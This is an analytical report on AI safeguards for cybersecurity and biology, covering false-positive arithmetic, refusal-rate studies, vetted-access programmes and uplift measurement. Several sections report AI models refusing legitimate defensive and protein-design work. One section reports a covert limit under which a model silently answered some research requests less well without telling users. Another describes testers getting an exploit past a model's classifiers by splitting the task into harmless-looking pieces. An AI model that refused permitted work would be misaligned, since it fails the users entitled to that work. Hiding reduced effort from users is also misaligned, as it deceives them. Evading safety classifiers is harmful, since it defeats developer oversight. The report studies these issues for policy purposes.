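Users can say who they are, but a misuser can make the same claim. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that such statements can even make models more likely to refuse. In a set of requests from a student cyber defence contest, models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these statements and sent the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of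 permission with attempts to trick them. Only evidence from outside the conversation can establish who is asking, which is the argument for vetted access.

Many false positives are classifier mistakes that a developer can reduce. A patient's question about a blood test is worded differently from a question about weapons, and a better classifier can learn to tell them apart. An assessor should therefore count these mistakes separately from blocked requests that are truly ambiguous.

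### The arithmetic of rare misuse

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier stops mostly legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones.

- Malicious requests stopped: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Legitimate requests stopped: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

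The classifier stops about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and fewer than 5% of the requests it stops are malicious. The general formula is

legitimate requests stopped per malicious one = f × (1 − p) ÷ (s × p),

where p is the malicious share of all requests, s is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags. The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

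| Case | Malicious stopped | Legitimate stopped | Legitimate per malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 990 | 19,980 | 20 |
| Only 100 requests are malicious | 99 | 19,998 | 202 |
| False-positive rate of 0.2% | 990 | 1,998 | 2 |
| Looser setting: catches 95%, flags 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 5 |

Developers usually have to choose between settings, so the difference between them matters more than the average. Moving from the looser setting to the original one blocks 40 more malicious requests and 14,985 more legitimate ones, or about 375 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. That could be a good tradeoff if one such malicious request might help someone start an epidemic, but a very bad one if the request is only to scan a website for known flaws.

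These figures count requests, not people. The 990 malicious requests might come from 30 people who keep rewording their requests until one gets through, in which case the classifier has mostly slowed them down.

### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, to be more certain of catching harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and says it made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers much larger than in any earlier launch. Users saw a notice when a flagged cybersecurity or biology request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

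Anthropic at first treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's 319-page safety document describing measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on work such as training infrastructure and chip design. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model still answered these requests, but less well than it could, and that users got no notice. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

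Researchers protested within hours of the launch on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits would hinder people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The next day, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

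A hidden downgrade does more damage than its share of traffic suggests. Suppose a researcher tries 20 ideas with the model's help and four fail. If the model may have been secretly downgraded, the researcher has to test all four again, even if no downgrade occurred. The developer's log would show no downgraded requests, so the repeated work would not be counted as a loss. Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its terms. Secrecy does help with that, because a notice would show rule-breakers which wording to change, but it also leaves everyone who does similar work unsure whether their requests were downgraded.

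Restrictions on biology took longer to ease. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The update mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much access professional biologists regained.

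How much legitimate users lost depends on what the launch is compared with. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Compared with that delay, biologists lost almost nothing in the first weeks, since they would not have had Fable 5 either way, and programmers gained early access. Compared with a launch with a precise filter, biologists lost the difference between Fable 5 and the model they got instead.

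Anthropic's own test results give a rough idea of that difference for programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 finished it, which probably accounts for most of the gap, though chance may account for some. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they prevented about one in twelve successes. The loss would be smaller for users who never do security work and far larger for security testers.

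The classifier that Anthropic trained during the June shutdown tightened the filter further. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, but Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags. As the arithmetic above shows, a 99% catch rate is compatible with almost any loss to legitimate users.

Anthropic loosened the filter again with Fable 5.1. It expects the new cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous ones did. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets the model look for software flaws. Part may only reverse the tightening after the shutdown. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model.

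Security workers had complained about such filters before Fable 5 existed. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The tool blocked the question as a cyber violation. The refusal delayed him until Anthropic approved his application for wider access a few days later.

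### Refusal rates in security and biology

Campbell and colleagues measured how often three models from 2024 refused requests for help with cyber defence. The 2,390 requests came from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

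These rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching answers for set phrases, including "could be used for", which may well appear in a helpful explanation of how to secure a server. In a sample of 200 answers, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled only 35% that way. The ranking of tasks is more credible than the rates themselves, although a phrase like that may distort the ranking too. The models are also more than two years old.

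*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) is a more careful test for biology. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that pose the same kind of task with a different target: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an officially listed agent or a toxin. The researchers sent each version five times to each of 19 models. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models.

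| Model | Ordinary human protein | Listed agent or toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |

Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while refusals of the riskiest ones were already at 100%, so on this test the change hurt legitimate users and benefited no one. The test also included 15 plainly harmful requests, and Grok 4.20 refused all of them, as did both Opus models. A model can therefore refuse blatantly harmful requests without refusing most ordinary protein work.

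The test included no jailbreak attempts, which a stricter filter may resist better. The requests about listed agents also had a research purpose, so a 100% refusal rate on them is partly a further loss to legitimate scientists.

Refusals can even obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models a biosecurity screening task with 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. Opus 4.8 initially answered in place of Fable 5 when a classifier intervened, so a biologist redirected from Fable 5 could have been refused a second time.

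### Who bears the refusals

Developers reply that most users rarely encounter the safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new filter against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. These figures include correct flags, so the rate of mistaken flags is lower.

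The two figures sound very different partly because one counts sessions and the other counts traffic. If each exchange had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a session of 100 exchanges would have nearly a 5% chance of containing at least one flag. A developer can therefore make the same filter look mild or severe by choosing whether to report the share of exchanges flagged or the share of sessions.

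The reply is true of ordinary users, who are the great majority, so it is a strong argument for precise filters. It does not answer the specialists' complaint, because refusals are concentrated on certain kinds of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured this for an earlier filter, which wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad general-knowledge test, but 26% of the far more advanced ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the gap may narrow. In Weidener and colleagues' test, Anthropic's four models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein and 84% of requests to design a harmless enzyme.

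An average flag rate can hide how often some users are flagged. In another invented example, a service has 100,000 users who each send 100 requests a month, and its filter flags 0.05% of the 10 million requests, or 5,000. That averages one flag per user every 20 months. But if 1,000 biologists and security testers receive 90% of the flags, each of them gets 4.5 a month, while everyone else gets one about every 16 years. If these specialists then give up and leave, the service's flag rate falls by about 90%, even though the filter has not improved.

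Automation increases the burden of refusals on legitimate users. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of tools for a biologist, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. If each step has an independent 5% chance of refusal, a 20-step chain finishes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An unattended program may stop at a refusal that a person could get past by rewording the request.

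Outsiders could check the developers' reply if companies published false-positive rates by subject and the share of all flags that falls on the most affected 1% of accounts. Companies should also report how many of those accounts later stopped using the model, since the refusal rate could fall simply because the most affected users have left.

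## Who gets vetted access and on what terms

A filter that blocks security work burdens the whole profession. Vetted access lifts most of that burden from people who pass a check and leaves it on those who fail, cannot apply or do not know that they can. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 security workers each lose 10 hours a month to a filter, or 100,000 hours in all. If the developer then opens a vetting programme and admits 7,000 of them, the total loss falls by 70%, to 30,000 hours a month. But the other 3,000 still lose 10 hours each, and they now compete for work with 7,000 colleagues who lose none. They may also wait longer for a better filter, because the customers with the most influence no longer need one.

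Whether that is acceptable depends on why the 3,000 lack vetted access. Some may rarely need the blocked functions, while others may be freelancers who need them every day but have no company to vouch for them.

### The reasoning for favouring defenders

A developer can give defenders a capability before attackers get it, or in a stronger form. Security researchers call this differential access. Its premise is that withholding a model only delays capable attackers, because they can turn to substitutes. A developer that considers only misuse will also withhold the capability from defenders, who may then wait longer than attackers.

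The more dangerous the capability, the fewer people should get it. Developers can encourage everyone to use modest capabilities, offer stronger ones through vetted access, and keep the strongest for a few defenders or for governments. A developer chooses those defenders by considering how safely an organisation can handle the tool and how many others depend on it. The maker of a widely used operating system does well on both criteria, while a small shop does badly on both. A rural water utility matters a great deal to its customers but may have no security staff.

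The shop can still benefit without access. If the maker of its operating system repairs a flaw, every business that installs the update is safer. But someone with access would have to find any flaws in the shop's own website on its behalf. An assessor should therefore check whether a programme lets approved users work for others.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a first group of organisations access to its unreleased Mythos Preview model. The group consisted of 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations,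 whose software is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

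Anthropic required new partners to meet its security standards and chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair at such an organisation protects many people. But it also favours size over need, since a hospital that serves 300,000 people falls far short of that figure, however weak its defences are.

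Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Its two hundred partners are at most one in a thousand of them. Many of the others asked for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying is easier for a company that already knows someone at Anthropic.

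### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this selection with an application process. It merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, creating three tiers that all include Mythos models. The table lists the terms on Anthropic's help page as of late 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
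| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |
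| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

The lowest tier is far more open than Glasswing was. It accepts regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the company's announcement. Volunteer maintainers can apply, as can individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Applicants must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Stricter rules begin on 15 December.

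Red Team Access requires much more. An applicant needs background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm must also prove its standing, for example with a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* notes that the model still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, even for those with this access.

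These rules can treat equally skilled people differently. A firm that has found one catalogued flaw may qualify, while a freelancer who has found ten in her own name cannot apply. Favoring companies makes some sense, because employees can notice a colleague's abuse and the company has assets that can be claimed through a contract or lawsuit. But the rules check whether an applicant has an employer more directly than whether she is trustworthy.

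Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used, which gives them an advantage over newcomers. A newcomer must show that it has authority to test critical systems, list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access, and then wait for a joint review with no deadline.

Approval at any tier covers only an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service, and its clients may not send requests to the model or see its raw output. The shop with the faulty website can still hire a firm whose staff do the work and hand over a finished report, because such managed services can get approval in about a week. But the shop cannot yet buy a tool from the firm to query the model itself with relaxed safeguards.

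### How much each tier withholds

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the safeguards of each tier with CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model tried each challenge five times per setting, for 50 trials in each. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt without the programme. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

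Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Its success rate was 68% under Red Team Access, so this test shows no loss of capability at that tier. Under Defense Access the rate was 8%, about 88% lower than without safeguards.

The measured success rate for Defense Access is imprecise. If the 50 trials were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19% could plausibly produce four successes. The trials were not fully independent, because five attempts at one challenge resemble each other, and all four successes might come from a single challenge whose steps looked harmless.

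The test also measures attacks, which Defense Access is not supposed to allow. It doesn't measure how often that tier still interrupts someone studying malicious software, though Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. It also doesn't show what the top tier adds, probably because that tier mostly permits different targets, such as flight systems, rather than greater skill.

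The Red Team result matters most for third parties. Because the safeguards stop almost nothing at that level, third parties' protection depends on whether Anthropic admitted the right people, whether those people guard their accounts, and whether Anthropic notices misuse in time.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically and then receive fewer refusals. In April it said it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It now runs the programme as Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development.

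OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login system or chaining several exploits together. One sample request is for a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts a browser's cookies, which a thief might want as much as a tester. The table lists these results alongside Anthropic's.

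| Access | Anthropic: operations that succeeded | OpenAI: advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 0% | 1.5% |
| Lower tier (Defense Access or Daybreak Blue) | 8% | 2.0% |
| Upper tier (Red Team Access or Daybreak Red) | 68% | 95.0% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable, because answering a request is easier than completing a whole operation. Within each column, though, nearly all the offensive capability becomes available only at the upper tier. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's separate filters but not the refusals trained into the model, and those refusals alone stop nearly everything on this test. The 95% result comes from a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

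In August, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals. By late 2026, according to its help page, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red, the upper tier, as an exception. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key.

GPT-6 Astra widened the gap between the tiers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. At launch, the general version allowed secure code review but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's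 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and public agencies.

About three months later, Blue users were still waiting. They can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI applies its standard safeguards when they use Astra or the newer Sol 6.1 and 6.2. An independent researcher therefore has to choose between the newest model and the one that refuses less.

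### Who should choose the defenders

In April the two companies disagreed openly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software could increasingly apply without staff deciding each case. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

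Anthropic argued for limiting initial access to Mythos Preview because the model could combine separate flaws into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). In June, Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that rivals would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It wanted to use that time to repair the software most people depend on.

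OpenAI also predicted in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that many providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones, and concluded that defenders needed good tools quickly. So the companies agreed that time was short, but they differed over whether a few important defenders could use that time better than thousands of ordinary ones, and over how much damage one wrongly admitted user might do.

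Anthropic has the stronger case on the second question when the model is very dangerous. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%, and with 200 it is about 87%. If 200,000 organisations had access and each had a hundredth of that risk, the developer should still expect about 20 leaks a year. A programme that large cannot count on preventing every leak, so it has to limit the harm each one can do, for example by using lower access tiers with stricter filters.

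OpenAI's objection that hand-picking is unfair is persuasive, but its own method also requires central decisions. The company still decides which documents count and what a lone researcher may do. In the same April announcement, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Since then the two programmes have become very similar. Anthropic accepts applications from individuals and aims to answer within two days. OpenAI reserves its strongest tools for approved organisations. Both put individuals in the lower tier, and both require security firms to make separate arrangements before using the tools to serve customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products through a partner scheme.

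The companies also have a commercial interest in this arrangement. As Axios points out, selective access lets them sell a dangerous capability while keeping it from most attackers, and it gives them influence over which security firms can compete. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be better suited to host such large security projects. If that body also decided who got access, developers would not have to choose among competing companies. But excluded defenders would gain nothing unless the body used different criteria.

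### Vetted access in biology

Biology programmes are newer and rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. OpenAI asks applicants about their channels for reporting misconduct, their controls against abuse by insiders and the named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI for third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. Public bodies are exempt from the compensation requirement if the law forbids them to agree to it. A drug company has lawyers who can assess this liability, but a three-person start-up may not be able to afford it.

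OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, which has been available worldwide to eligible organisations since 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists* said that biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus models for now, while the company built a programme with the US government to give professionals access to Mythos. That programme was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that researchers can now apply. Approval for cybersecurity does not carry over to this programme, so a hospital that defends its network and studies viruses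 has to pass two checks.

Amateur and unaffiliated biologists have fewer options than independent security researchers, who can get into the lower tier. The stricter rule is easier to defend in biology, where one mistake could contribute to an epidemic. Legitimate biologists are also probably less likely than security researchers to work alone, since most need a laboratory.

### What Glasswing's partners found

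The strongest evidence for vetted access is the number of flaws partners found. Between April and July 2026, they used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. The organisations have so far rated more than 33,000 of the total high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic that the models had saved them months or years of work.

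These numbers come from a survey that only some partners answered. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of organisations at 33. These organisations sorted their findings in different ways and reported an average of about 3,900 vulnerabilities each, though a few very large companies may account for most of them.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. If impact means the number of flaws, the total would be at least about 645,000, and the other 167 or so partners would need to have found about 3,100 each. This is possible but seems optimistic, because about three-quarters of all partners joined only in June and some of them lost access that month. The partners with the most to report may also have been the most likely to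 respond.

The number of flaws found doesn't measure how many people were protected. Some flaws were probably in code that only one company uses, some would have been found without Mythos, and a flaw endangers people until someone fixes it. Still, fixing even a tenth of 33,000 serious flaws would be a large benefit, and people who could never have joined the programme share in it when they update a phone or web browser.

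### Who remains outside

The main barriers to access are now paperwork, credentials and location, which affect some groups much more than others. Price matters less than it did, because Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, whereas Mythos Preview cost $25 once the credits ran out.

**Small firms** take longer to recoup the work of getting access, because that work does not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose the application and required security controls take 60 hours, and access then saves each user five hours a month. A team of 50 would make up the time in about a week, while a consultant working alone would need a year.

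**Volunteer maintainers** can get Defense Access, but they also have to handle the flaws that others report. A company with Mythos may send a volunteer dozens of accurate reports to read in their spare time. Anthropic says the bottleneck is no longer finding flaws but checking, disclosing and repairing them. Its $4 million in donations helps with this work, but it promised 25 times as much in usage credits.

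**Independent researchers** lose out most clearly, because neither company lets them apply for its offensive tier. For those whose work fits the lower tier, the check can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. Willison, a software developer who writes independently about AI, had described the original restriction in April as bad news for anyone who was not a trusted partner.

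Defenders abroad may face obstacles unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, and whether someone there could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in every review for the top tier, so a European power company's access depends partly on officials who do not answer to its customers. This dependence affected foreign users of Mythos 5 in June.

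### Privacy and unauthorised access

Vetting also burdens those who pass, mostly by reducing their privacy. Individual applicants to Anthropic's programme have to pass its identity check. Helton, whose question about git hooks Claude Code refused in April, compares the scheme to the checks banks must make on their customers. He observes that it rules out anonymous offensive research. Some researchers use pseudonyms for good reasons, for instance because a company has threatened to sue them over a flaw they reported.

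Data retention may be a greater burden than the identity check. Anthropic requires it to look for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review requests that the software flags. A security team's requests can describe a client's network or weaknesses that the team has not yet fixed. Anyone who broke into the stored data would learn where to attack. A penetration tester may also have promised clients that no outside company will keep their information.

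Large organisations have more control over data retention. Those with an existing exemption can use the programme without it, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI treats such exemptions as separate from Daybreak approval. It warns individuals that they may permanently lose their account if they lose all their security keys and recovery keys.

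Developers have a strong reason to retain records, though. When a model refuses almost nothing, as with Red Team Access, the records may be the developer's only way to notice that an approved user has turned to crime or that someone has stolen an account.

Vetting may already have failed at least once. US officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the public evidence does not settle whether the group got in or what it did. If it did get in, a suspected adversary had, for a time, a tool that Anthropic was still withholding from most of the defenders who had asked for it.

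## Estimating how much a model helps a misuser

A leaked account or a request that slips past a filter matters only if the model lets someone do something they could not have done anyway. To judge this, an assessor needs an estimate of uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Published estimates disagree. AI models from the same few months of 2025 made novices more than three times as accurate on written biology questions, but made no clear difference to novices working in a laboratory. The disagreement is partly about arithmetic and partly about what researchers compare the model with.

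### Differences and ratios

Let p₀ be a person's chance of success without the model and p₁ the chance with it. Then

uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀.

Most serious attacks have several stages, and failure at any stage ends the attack. If an attack has three stages with success chances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, each assuming that the earlier stages worked, the chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008. A model that raises the first chance to 0.8 doubles the total to 0.016. This increase sounds alarming when reported as a doubling but trivial when reported as a rise of 0.8 percentage points. Attackers who make 1,000 attempts a year would succeed 16 times on average instead of 8, but someone who makes five attempts will probably fail every time with or without the model.

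Ratios are convenient for combining stages because they multiply. Doubling all three chances, for example, makes the attack eight times as likely to succeed. Ratios also show where help matters most. The first stage can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most, since no chance exceeds 1, while the second could improve tenfold. But to estimate how many more attacks will succeed, an assessor multiplies the number of attempts by the difference in the chance of success rather than the ratio.

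*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplication, but with a different formula for stages an attacker can pass in more than one way. For example, someone might enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the chances of success are 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. Doubling the chance of exploiting a flaw to 0.2 raises the combined chance to only 0.44, which is 1.19 times as high. A test of one skill can therefore overstate uplift for an attacker who has another way in.

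The two measures can also rank real results differently. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of Mythos 5.1 and the less capable Opus 5 with safeguards off. In one test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. In another, they had to find flaws in open-source software themselves and use those flaws to take control of it.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Difference | Ratio |
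|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known Firefox crash | 52.4% | 98.0% | 45.6 points | 1.9 |
| Find a flaw and take control | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.6 points | 4.3 |
| Find a flaw | 79.4% | 78.7% | −0.7 points | 1.0 |

The second row assumes one attempt at each of about 830 starting points, of which Opus 5 succeeded at 4 and Mythos 5.1 at 17. Mythos 5.1's advantage over Opus 5 is largest for known crashes when measured as a difference, and for the much harder task of going from nothing to full control when measured as a ratio. Someone who only wants to find flaws gains nothing by using Mythos 5.1 instead of Opus 5.

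### The choice of comparison

The value of p₀ depends on what the person is assumed to have instead of the model. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a misuser has a 30% chance of success with a new model.

| What the misuser has instead | Chance of success | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Any tool available in 2021 | 11% | 19 points | 2.7 |
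| Anything except AI, including forums and accomplices | 14% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| The best model still available | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |

Researchers who run trials usually compare a model with internet search because they can block AI tools in a control group's browsers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the tools of 2021 as the comparison for help with known biological and chemical threats. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a comparison.

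Only the last row measures the effect of withholding one model, because a determined person who cannot get that model will use the next best one. However, a strong public model is a poor substitute if its safeguards refuse the task and the person cannot get around them.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison for Fable 5.1. Because flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over that model on cyber tasks. This holds only if the classifiers catch the requests that would help an attacker. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known flaws out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from it alone. But in four sessions they split the task into harmless-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 work on those, and obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do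 as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing in those sessions, which could be tested by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone.

When each model is compared only with the best one already available, many small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If eight successive models each raise a misuser's chance of success by a fifth, every release looks minor, but by the eighth the chance has more than quadrupled. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available in 2021, reveals the trend. A developer needs the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the technology has become, and the comparison with the best available model to judge whether holding back one more model would help.

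### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

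The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes, these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

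Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the work was much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open whether AI helped.

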